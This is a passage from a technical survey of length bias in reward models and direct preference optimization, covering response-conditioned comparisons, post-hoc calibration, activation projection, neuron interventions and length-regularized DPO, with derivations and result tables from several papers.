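Sometimes the user wants an answer of a certain length. If the question about bread begins by asking for 100 words or less, the 60-word answer should beat the 140-word one. An earlier method taught reward models to follow such requests by adding them to prompts and reversing the label whenever only the rejected answer complied. When Cai and colleagues trained reward models on variants of this data, the models learned the instructions quickly, choosing the compliant answer 85% to 95% of the time. But their accuracy on quality was only 50% to 63%, about the same as without the added data.

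Their alternative is to hold the answer fixed and compare two prompts. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model asks which of two answers better fits a prompt. The response-conditioned version asks which of two prompts an answer fits better:

$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2 \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)\big).$$

Take the bread pair again, with the 140-word answer chosen and the 60-word answer rejected. It yields two new comparisons:

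| Answer | Better prompt | Worse prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 140 words (chosen) | Why does bread go stale? | The same question, in 100 words or less |
| 60 words (rejected) | The same question, in 100 words or less | Why does bread go stale? |

The long answer fits the plain question better than the version that asks for brevity, because it breaks that request. The short answer fits the version with the request better, since meeting the request makes up for some of its weakness as an answer to the plain question. Creating these comparisons doesn't require rewriting any answers or, as Cai and colleagues point out, using an outside language model. The reward model trains on them along with the original pairs, which roughly doubles the amount of data.

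Both rows of the table are necessary. When trained on only the first, the reward model learned to lower the score for any length instruction, even when the answer complied. Training on either row alone left accuracy on quality at 50% to 59%, close to that of an ordinary reward model.

It is less obvious why this should reduce length bias. The answer is the same on both sides of each new comparison, so a bonus for length cancels. If $r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,\ell(y)$, where $\ell(y)$ is the length of the answer, then

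$$r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y) = q(x_1,y) - q(x_2,y).$$

A reward model could fit every new comparison and still keep its bonus $b$, especially since the original pairs still favor long answers. Cai and colleagues argue that the model learns to distinguish requests about length from requests about content. This may happen in practice, but the loss does not guarantee it.

Testing the effect required pairs in which length did not predict the label. GPT-4o rewrote each held-out pair twice, once with the rejected answer longer and once with it shorter. A program checked the lengths, and GPT-4o checked that each rewrite was as good as its original. Twenty volunteers then judged 10 pairs each on content alone and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. The table shows reward model accuracy on this test.

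| Starting model | Ordinary | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

This is better evidence than accuracy on the original labels, because always picking the longer answer would score 50%. The gains suggest the method recovered some quality signal as well as reducing the bias. When the researchers rewrote chosen answers at three lengths, the ordinary reward model's scores rose with length, while the response-conditioned model's scores stayed nearly flat. According to a later summary of the work, the method also beat random pairing.

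Policies trained with PPO improved less clearly. With reward models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy won 40% of comparisons against its starting point under the ordinary reward, 45% under ODIN and 49% under the response-conditioned reward. Average lengths were 597, 336 and 277, respectively. None of the policies won more than half, so unless many comparisons were ties, the correction mostly limited the damage from training.

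### The same idea in DPO

The response-conditioned comparison also works without a separate reward model, though the derivation needs an extra step. DPO rewrites the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers share a prompt. Here two prompts share an answer, and it would not cancel. Cai and colleagues therefore start from the probability of a prompt given an answer, so that the leftover term depends only on the answer. Bayes' rule turns this into the joint probability of prompt and answer, and the loss for the chosen answer becomes

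$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(x,y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x_\ell,y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_\ell,y_c)}\right),$$

where $x_\ell$ is the prompt with a length request that the answer breaks. The loss for the rejected answer has the same form, with the length request on the winning side. A joint probability includes the probability of the prompt itself, so training can also lower this loss by changing how likely the model finds the wording of the prompt, which does nothing for its answers. The two losses push in opposite directions on this point, which should limit the problem.

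The table compares the result with ordinary DPO and with R-DPO, which adds a length penalty. Each cell gives the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval prompts, as judged by an AI, and the average response length.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | Response-conditioned DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5%, 517 | 40.4%, 583 | 45.4%, 208 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4%, 261 | 34.2%, 235 | 44.6%, 228 |
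| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3%, 436 | 49.1%, 466 | 58.1%, 202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.5%, 248 | 42.6%, 216 | 64.3%, 205 |

The response-conditioned policies won most often and wrote the shortest answers of the three in every row, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain their lead. No model in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, and the judge did not check whether the answers were correct.

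### Curated data and reversed bias

Developers who generate their own comparisons can correct for length when they label them. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a policy that scores its own answers to make new preference pairs. Winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. After a length penalty was added to the scores, they were on average 21 characters shorter. Unlike subsampling, this method discards no data, but both assume that longer answers don't deserve to win more often.

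Skewed comparisons matter more when training runs in rounds, because each round's policy generates the answers compared in the next. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), adding a length penalty to repeated rounds of DPO cut average length only from 1,709 to 1,689, and R-DPO cut it to 1,613. The paper's method, which tries to stop the preferences from drifting, reduced length more.

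Current public reward models rely on larger and more carefully selected datasets. Some developers also collect several kinds of judgment on the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, released preferences to complement existing ratings, so that others could compare training a reward model on ratings with training it on preferences, using matched data. Ratings of single answers can help a curator find pairs in which the shorter answer is better, but people may favor long answers in these ratings too.

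Fein and colleagues suggested that careful selection of training pairs may be why some newer reward models give lower scores to correct but wordy solutions. They had no controlled comparison to test this, but the balancing experiment in *A Long Way to Go* provides a small one. With the same base model and loss, changing only the selection of pairs made the correlation between reward and length slightly negative on WebGPT and Stack, although the WebGPT model lost nearly all its accuracy.

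A curator could easily overcorrect when balancing the pairs. In the example with 100 pairs, removing winners that look wordy might leave 20 wins for the longer answers and 30 for the shorter ones. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn to prefer the shorter answer, even though the longer one was better in 60 of the original 100. The curator can't detect this mistake by counting wins, because the right proportion depends on how often the longer answer is actually better.

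## Correcting a reward model after training

Balancing or rewriting comparisons only helps developers who are about to train a reward model. Someone using a public reward model may not have its training data, or may not want to pay for retraining. Several methods therefore start from a biased reward model that is already trained. Some adjust its scores, some change its internal activations while it scores an answer, and one continues its training. They all need an estimate of how much length contributes to a score, and that estimate depends heavily on which answers they compare.

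### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a biased reward as the sum of two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + b(\ell).$$

Here $r^{*}$ is the reward without the bias, and $b$ is a bonus or penalty that depends only on $\ell$, the answer's length in characters. They estimate $b$ from a large set of answers that the reward model has already scored, using a standard smoothing technique called locally weighted regression:

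1. For an answer of length $\ell$, take the fixed fraction of all scored answers whose lengths are closest to $\ell$.
2. Give each of these the weight $\big(1 - (d/d_{\max})^3\big)^3$, where $d$ is its distance from $\ell$ and $d_{\max}$ is the distance of the farthest one. Answers of nearly the same length count almost fully, and the farthest counts for nothing.
3. Fit a weighted straight line of reward against length, and read off its value at $\ell$.
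4. Reduce the weight of answers whose rewards lie far from the fitted values, then fit again. Repeat this a few times.
5. Subtract the final fitted value from the answer's reward.

The fitted values form a smooth curve of typical reward at each length. Suppose answers of about 400 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of about 900 characters score 1.6. The method attributes the whole 0.6 difference to bias, so the longer answer ranks higher after correction only if it originally scored more than 0.6 higher. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Unlike a fixed penalty per character, the curve also adapts to the range of each reward model's scores.

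The method assumes that the bias changes gradually with length and that there are enough scored answers around each length. A stronger assumption is that, whatever the lengths of two answers to a prompt, neither is better on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^{*}(x,y_1) - r^{*}(x,y_2) \mid \ell_1, \ell_2\big] = 0.$$

If longer answers tend to be better, subtracting the curve removes credit they deserve, just as subtracting a straight line does. Huang and colleagues recognize that the assumption can fail, for example when every prompt asks for a brief answer, so they let the user multiply the curve by a constant $\gamma$ before subtracting it. A value of 0 leaves the reward unchanged, and a value of 1 subtracts the full curve. Whatever the value of $\gamma$, the correction treats a useful example the same as a repeated sentence of equal length, because $b$ depends only on length.

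### What the gain on RewardBench measures

Huang and colleagues applied the method to 33 reward models on RewardBench. Local regression alone raised the average score by about 2.9 points, and applying it after a length penalty raised the score by 3.11. Local regression alone lowered the scores of five models, by about one point at most. The average absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

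However, RewardBench favors short answers. A rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, and 90% in the category of difficult chat prompts. Making a length-biased model choose short answers more often can therefore raise its score even if it gets no better at recognizing quality. The average gain was largest at $\gamma = 1.4$, which goes beyond removing the correlation with length and makes the reward favor shorter answers.

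RM-Bench is a fairer test because it balances the styles of correct and incorrect answers. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida applied local regression to two reward models, FsfairX (built on Llama 3) and a 2-billion-parameter version of GRM (built on Gemma 2).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
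| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, corrected | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, corrected | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

For GRM, the correction nearly closed the gap between Easy and Hard and slightly raised the average. For FsfairX, it replaced a 39-point advantage for elaborate answers with a 20-point advantage for plain ones. FsfairX's average stayed the same, so the overcorrection isn't visible from the average alone.

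### Training on the corrected rewards

Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to label pairs for DPO. A policy had generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and they used the answer with the highest corrected reward as the chosen one and the answer with the lowest as the rejected one. Shinoda and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with the same two policies and also used FsfairX as a reward model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and average lengths in characters.

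| Tested by | Policy | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 41.8%, 2,404 | 51.4%, 1,867 |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 62.8%, 2,365 | 69.5%, 1,798 |
| Shinoda and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 37.8%, 2,368 | 43.1%, 1,929 |
| Shinoda and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 55.3%, 1,931 | 60.6%, 1,522 |

Both teams found that correcting the reward model led to shorter answers and higher length-controlled win rates, though the gains were smaller in the repeat. Shinoda and colleagues also reported ordinary win rates, which fell from 49.7% to 47.1% for Llama and from 58.6% to 51.3% for Gemma. The judge may have favored the longer answers for their length, or the shorter ones may have left out something useful.

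A simple penalty of 0.001 per character did almost as well in the original experiment, with a length-controlled win rate of 67.5% for Gemma. Huang and colleagues also tested the policies on eight benchmarks, including grade-school math and general knowledge. DPO with the original rewards lowered the average score, and both the penalty and local regression made the drop smaller. This suggests the corrections did not make the policies less accurate, at least on questions with short, checkable answers.

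### Fitting a curve and training again

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* also estimates a curve, but uses it to retrain the reward model instead of subtracting it. A small network learns to predict rewards from an answer's length by maximizing the correlation between its output and the actual rewards. It receives the length encoded as 32 numbers, much as a transformer encodes a word's position in a text. The reward model then learns to make its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions.

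The curve they found rises up to about 100 tokens and then flattens, so a straight line fits it poorly. Suppose answer lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 300 tokens, and the bonus grows by 1 point over the first 100 tokens and then stays constant. The best straight line rises by about 0.26 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting it leaves a bonus of 0.74 points for lengthening an answer from 0 to 100 tokens and creates a penalty of 0.52 points for lengthening it from 100 to 300.

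Retraining takes more work than subtracting a curve and requires preference pairs, but the reward model can learn to use other features of the answers instead of length. Zhao and colleagues tested the result with best-of-8 and with DPO on 8,000 pairs relabeled by the reward models. The table shows the ordinary win rate against the starting model, judged by GPT-4, and the average number of tokens.

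| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-8 | Gemma 2 9B, best-of-8 | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Gemma 2 9B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8%, 148 | 65.8%, 179 | 61.7%, 254 | 59.8%, 267 |
| Length penalty | 74.5%, 144 | 65.6%, 158 | 62.9%, 227 | 60.0%, 250 |
| *ODIN* | 75.6%, 115 | 65.2%, 168 | 63.2%, 244 | 61.2%, 214 |
| Fitted curve | 76.4%, 125 | 67.8%, 123 | 67.3%, 174 | 61.6%, 189 |

The fitted-curve model had the highest win rate in every column and the shortest answers in all but the first, so a judge's preference for length is unlikely to explain its lead. It beat ODIN by 0.4 to 4.2 points. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the DPO policies satisfied 19.0% and 19.6% of prompts, compared with 17.4% and 18.0% for policies trained with the ordinary reward model. None of these tests directly measures factual accuracy.

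### Projecting out a verbosity direction

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Just before it produces a score, the model has condensed the prompt and answer into a vector of activations, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers look for a direction in this space that corresponds to verbosity. They take verbose and concise correct solutions to the same GSM8K problems, average the activations of each group, and scale the difference to length 1:

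$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{verbose}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{concise}}}{\big\|\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{verbose}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{concise}}\big\|}.$$

When the model scores a new answer, they remove the part of its activations that lies along this direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the setting they used for length, the operation removes the entire component of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{p}$. If the last layer computes the score as $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ plus a constant, the reward changes by $-(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})$. The factor $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}$ is positive if the last layer rewards movement toward verbosity and negative if it penalizes that movement. The same operation can therefore remove either bias, so the developer doesn't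 need to know in advance which one the model has.

The choice of examples matters more than the algebra. Both groups contain correct solutions to the same problems, so the difference between them should contain little information about the problem or about correctness. A regression of reward on length does not hold the problem or correctness fixed in this way. But the direction will also pick up anything else the verbose rewrites have in common, such as clumsy wording.

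The next table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test described earlier, before and after the projection.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |

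AllenAI-Llama-8B improved most on verbose solutions and almost not at all on concise ones. The two Skywork-Qwen models also recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to verbosity, while Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was not statistically significant. DeBERTa lost its preference for verbose solutions but could not recognize correct ones, so its accuracy fell to slightly below chance.

Fein and colleagues ran the corrected models on RewardBench 2 to see whether the projection had made their judgments worse on other kinds of prompts. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models lost no accuracy, but AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The researchers describe the corrected models as statistically no worse than the originals, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the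 leaderboard.

One direction may not hold all the information about length. The team trained a linear classifier to tell long answers from short ones by their activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the chance that the classifier ranked a random long answer above a random short one fell from 99.6% to 50.9%, where guessing gives 50%. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 100% to 77%, so that model also encodes length in other directions.

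### Intervening on individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues adjust individual neurons throughout the network to target five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the prompt. They run the reward model on 500 RewardBench examples, correlate each neuron's activation with each feature, and select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the model scores a new answer, they replace each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples. These neurons then have the same activations for short and long answers, so any difference in reward must come through the rest of the network.

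The researchers used a search over the 500 examples to set how many neurons to replace for each feature. The search selected about 21,000 of GRM's 1.2 million neurons and 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million. Most were in the early layers.

The researchers present their method as a way to avoid the usual trade-off, in which accuracy rises where length was misleading and falls where it was helpful. For FsfairX on RewardBench, there was little correction of any kind:

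| | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| Neuron intervention | 95.3% | 78.0% |
| Local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% |

The gap remained at 17 points after the neuron intervention, while local regression reduced it to between 7 and 8. On RM-Bench, Hard accuracy for FsfairX fell slightly, from 49.8% to 49.0%. For GRM it rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while Easy accuracy fell by half a point. Replacing so few neurons may leave most of the length information intact, and a neuron whose activation tracks length doesn't necessarily have much influence on the score.

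DPO policies trained on the resulting labels still improved in most comparisons. With FsfairX, the Llama policy's ordinary win rate rose from 49.7% to 51.2% and its length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%. Average length fell only from 2,368 to 2,345 characters, so the gain probably came from something other than reduced length bias, possibly the other four features.

### A re-test with best-of-N

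Lamparth and colleagues compared local regression and the activation projection on the five reward models from the GSM8K test. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both this paper and the projection paper, so the comparison isn't an independent test of the projection.

A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on different prompts, 512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K. For AlpacaEval they built a new verbosity direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt. Unlike the GSM8K pairs, these answers could differ in quality as well as length.

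By the measure it targets, local regression succeeded. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and the within-prompt correlations show a different result:

| Reward model | Original | Local regression | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
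| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 |

On AlpacaEval, local regression reversed the sign of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length for all three Skywork models and strengthened AllenAI-Llama-8B's slight preference for short answers. The average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On GSM8K, local regression instead left all five models favoring longer solutions. The four newer models, whose correlations had been between −0.02 and +0.03, ended between +0.07 and +0.15. The projection moved all five models' correlations closer to zero on AlpacaEval and to within about 0.01 of zero on GSM8K.

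The researchers then measured the quality of the selected answers. For AlpacaEval, the table gives each corrected model's length-controlled win rate against the answers the original model picked, so 50% means no change. For GSM8K, it gives the share of selected solutions that were correct.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, local regression | AlpacaEval, projection | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, local regression | GSM8K, projection |
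|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The projection improved the AlpacaEval results for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, which grades answers on correctness, only DeBERTa clearly improved, and the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. Local regression helped two models on AlpacaEval and hurt two. Its largest effect on correctness was a 3.6-point drop for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B acquired a similar preference for longer solutions without losing any accuracy, so the correlation between reward and length does not by itself predict a loss of accuracy.

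### Why a pooled fit misjudges answers to one prompt

The assumption behind local regression is about two answers to the same prompt, but the method fits a single curve to answers from many prompts. Differences between prompts can then distort the correction, as in the earlier example with the capital of Australia and the French Revolution.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a straight line. Let $\beta_w$ be the slope of reward against length among answers to the same prompt, and assume it is the same for every prompt. Let $\beta_b$ be the slope of the line through the prompts' average lengths and average rewards. If a share $s$ of the total variance in length comes from differences between prompts, the pooled slope is

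$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} = (1-s)\,\beta_w + s\,\beta_b.$$

Subtracting the pooled line leaves a slope within each prompt of

$$\beta_w - \beta_{\text{pooled}} = s\,(\beta_w - \beta_b).$$

Subtracting the pooled length slope from the reward removes length bias within prompts only if the within-prompt and between-prompt slopes are equal, or if all prompts have answers of the same average length. Suppose reward rises by 0.2 per 100 words within a prompt and by 0.6 per 100 words between prompts, and three-quarters of the variance in length is between prompts. The pooled slope is then 0.5, so the correction turns a within-prompt bonus of 0.2 per 100 words into a penalty of 0.3. Best-of-N will favor answers that are too short, even though the pooled correlation between length and corrected reward is exactly zero. A local regression has the same problem at each point on its curve.

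The formula may also explain why the errors had opposite signs on the two sets of prompts. AlpacaEval mixes quick questions with requests for essays and detailed advice. If the reward models generally score essays and detailed advice higher than short answers, the slope between prompts is steep and the correction penalizes length too much. In GSM8K, harder problems probably lead to longer solutions that are wrong more often and score lower. That would make the slope between problems negative, and subtracting it would give a bonus to the longer attempts at every problem. In the earlier GSM8K data, wrong attempts were slightly longer on average than correct ones, so this bonus could well reduce accuracy.

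The projection mostly avoids this difficulty because each prompt contributes equally to the long and short groups, so differences between prompts largely cancel. The small network of Zhao and colleagues lacks this protection because its only input is an answer's length and it is trained on batches that mix prompts. Their reward model is still trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which may limit the problem.

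Lamparth and colleagues used $\gamma = 1$ throughout, and a smaller value might have helped where the correction had the right sign but was too strong. But on AlpacaEval, AllenAI-Llama-8B already slightly favored short answers to the same prompt, and the pooled curve pushed it further in that direction, so any positive $\gamma$ would probably have made the bias worse. A more direct remedy is to subtract each prompt's average length and average reward before fitting, which removes the differences between prompts. This requires several answers to each prompt, which best-of-N and GRPO already produce. The re-test did not include this method.

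Even a correction fitted within prompts can remove useful signal. The projection brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation with length on AlpacaEval almost to zero, but the answers the corrected model selected won only 46.2% of comparisons against the original model's, the worst result in the re-test. The original model's slight preference for shorter answers may have been justified, or the direction built from the longest and shortest answers may have contained some of the quality signal.

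## Length in direct preference optimization and a penalty for it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can teach a policy to write too much, even though it has no separate reward model for a developer to correct. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DPO raised the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of hard Russian-language prompts from 1,388 tokens to 2,064. Researchers have proposed several changes to DPO's loss to prevent this, but they disagree about the cause, and even about whether the loss favors long or short answers.

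### The implicit reward

The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. So we can read a reward off any policy's probabilities, apart from $Z(x)$, which cancels within a pair. Training then minimizes $-\log\sigma(u)$, where the margin $u$ is

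$$u = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

Each term is the implicit reward of one answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The implicit reward is therefore a sum:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

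An answer of 140 tokens has 140 terms and an answer of 60 tokens has 60.

### Does the sum favor long answers or short ones?

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, says that summed log-probabilities bias DPO toward shorter answers. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) says instead that the log-ratio tends to rise with length and so favors longer answers.

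The first claim is true of raw log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is never positive, so the total falls as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 60-token answer totals −42 and a 140-token answer −97. But DPO subtracts the reference policy's total, which also falls with length. The two policies are usually identical when training starts, so the implicit reward is zero for an answer of any length. *SimPO* (2024), which proposes a method with no reference policy, describes DPO's reward as implicitly normalized by the reference.

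Once training begins, $\rho_t$ can have either sign. If it averages +0.01 per token, the sums are 1.4 for the long answer and 0.6 for the short one, so the long answer has the higher sum. If it averages −0.01, the sums are −1.4 and −0.6, so the short answer does. The negative case is common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers first. The average log-ratio on those answers is then roughly minus the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, so it starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away. Extra tokens move the sum further from zero in either direction, so neither claim holds in general.

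The direction comes mainly from the preference pairs. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\Big].$$

The weight $\sigma(-u)$ starts at 0.5 for every pair. If the chosen answer is longer, the update raises the probabilities of more tokens than it lowers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that when longer answers win more often, these updates add up and the policy learns to write more. If shorter answers usually won, the updates would push the policy toward shorter answers.

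Two groups argue that the formula itself adds a bias. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO overestimates the reward of a long chosen answer, and that the pair then contributes more to the gradient. But a larger margin $u$ makes the weight $\sigma(-u)$ smaller, so any extra contribution must come from the number of tokens. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the derivative of the loss with respect to an answer's probability, which is inversely proportional to that probability. A long chosen answer is very improbable, so it seems to get a much stronger push. However, training adjusts the model's parameters, and a parameter's effect on a probability is proportional to that probability. The two factors cancel, leaving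 the gradient above, which gives both answers the same weight.

The experiment by Lu and colleagues is more convincing than the argument. They trained on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The chosen answer was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. Before DPO, a 13-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7% on five benchmarks. It averaged 51.0% after training on the first set and 40.6% after training on the second. Its accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 37.2% to 6.0% after training on the second set. When every rejected answer is the longer one, each update lowers more token probabilities than it raises, which could explain the drop. The sum over tokens therefore matters because it amplifies a length gap in the data.

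### Small gaps in the data and long answers in the output

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured this amplification in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogues, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Answers were longer at lower values of $\beta$, which let the policy move farther from the reference.

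To find the cause, Park and colleagues compared implicit reward with length. The two had little or no correlation on the answers in the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on answers that the trained policy wrote. They concluded that the implicit reward extrapolates badly to answers unlike its training data, much as a separate reward model does.

Part of that correlation may arise even if nothing in training favored length. The average of $\rho_t$ over the tokens a policy might write next is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer samples from the policy tend to accumulate a higher implicit reward. The doubling in answer length is better evidence of a problem than the correlation.

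Smaller models seem to rely more on length. When Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression at three model sizes, length explained much more of the implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. They suggest that a model with little capacity depends more on simple features.

### Length-regularized DPO

Park and colleagues add a length penalty to the objective before deriving the loss. With a cost of $\alpha$ per token, the reward becomes $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, and the optimal policy is

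$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big((r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta\big).$$

Solving for $r$ as before gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|.$$

The labels still depend on $r$, so the loss for a pair, known as R-DPO, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(u + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big).$$

It may look wrong that a penalty on length adds a positive term when the chosen answer is longer. But the new term helps to explain the label, which leaves less for the policy to explain. If the longer answer won, its length already accounts for part of the win, and the policy learns less from the pair. The weight in the gradient becomes $\sigma(-u-\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|))$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, its value at the start of training is:

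| Chosen answer | Added to the margin | Initial gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens longer | +1 | 0.27 |
| Same length | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens shorter | −1 | 0.73 |

The sign of the length term is easy to get wrong. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) prints it as a minus. Code that followed this version would give the weight of 0.73 to pairs with a longer winner and train the policy to write longer responses.

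The term accounts for part of each preference label, as the bias-only expert does in *Loose lips sink ships*. That expert learned its share from the data, whereas the developer fixes $\alpha$ in advance. Setting $\alpha = 0.01$ assumes that if two answers deserve equal reward once the length penalty is subtracted, the one with 100 extra tokens should win 73% of the time. If it actually wins 60% of the time, the margin that fits those labels is $\log(0.6/0.4) - 1$, or about −0.6, so the policy learns to prefer the shorter answer even though the longer one won more often. This is overcorrection if the longer answers deserved to win.

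The right value of $\alpha$ also depends on $\beta$. In the optimal policy, each extra token multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, ten extra tokens cut the odds to 37% of what they would have been. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same ten tokens cut the odds to 14%.

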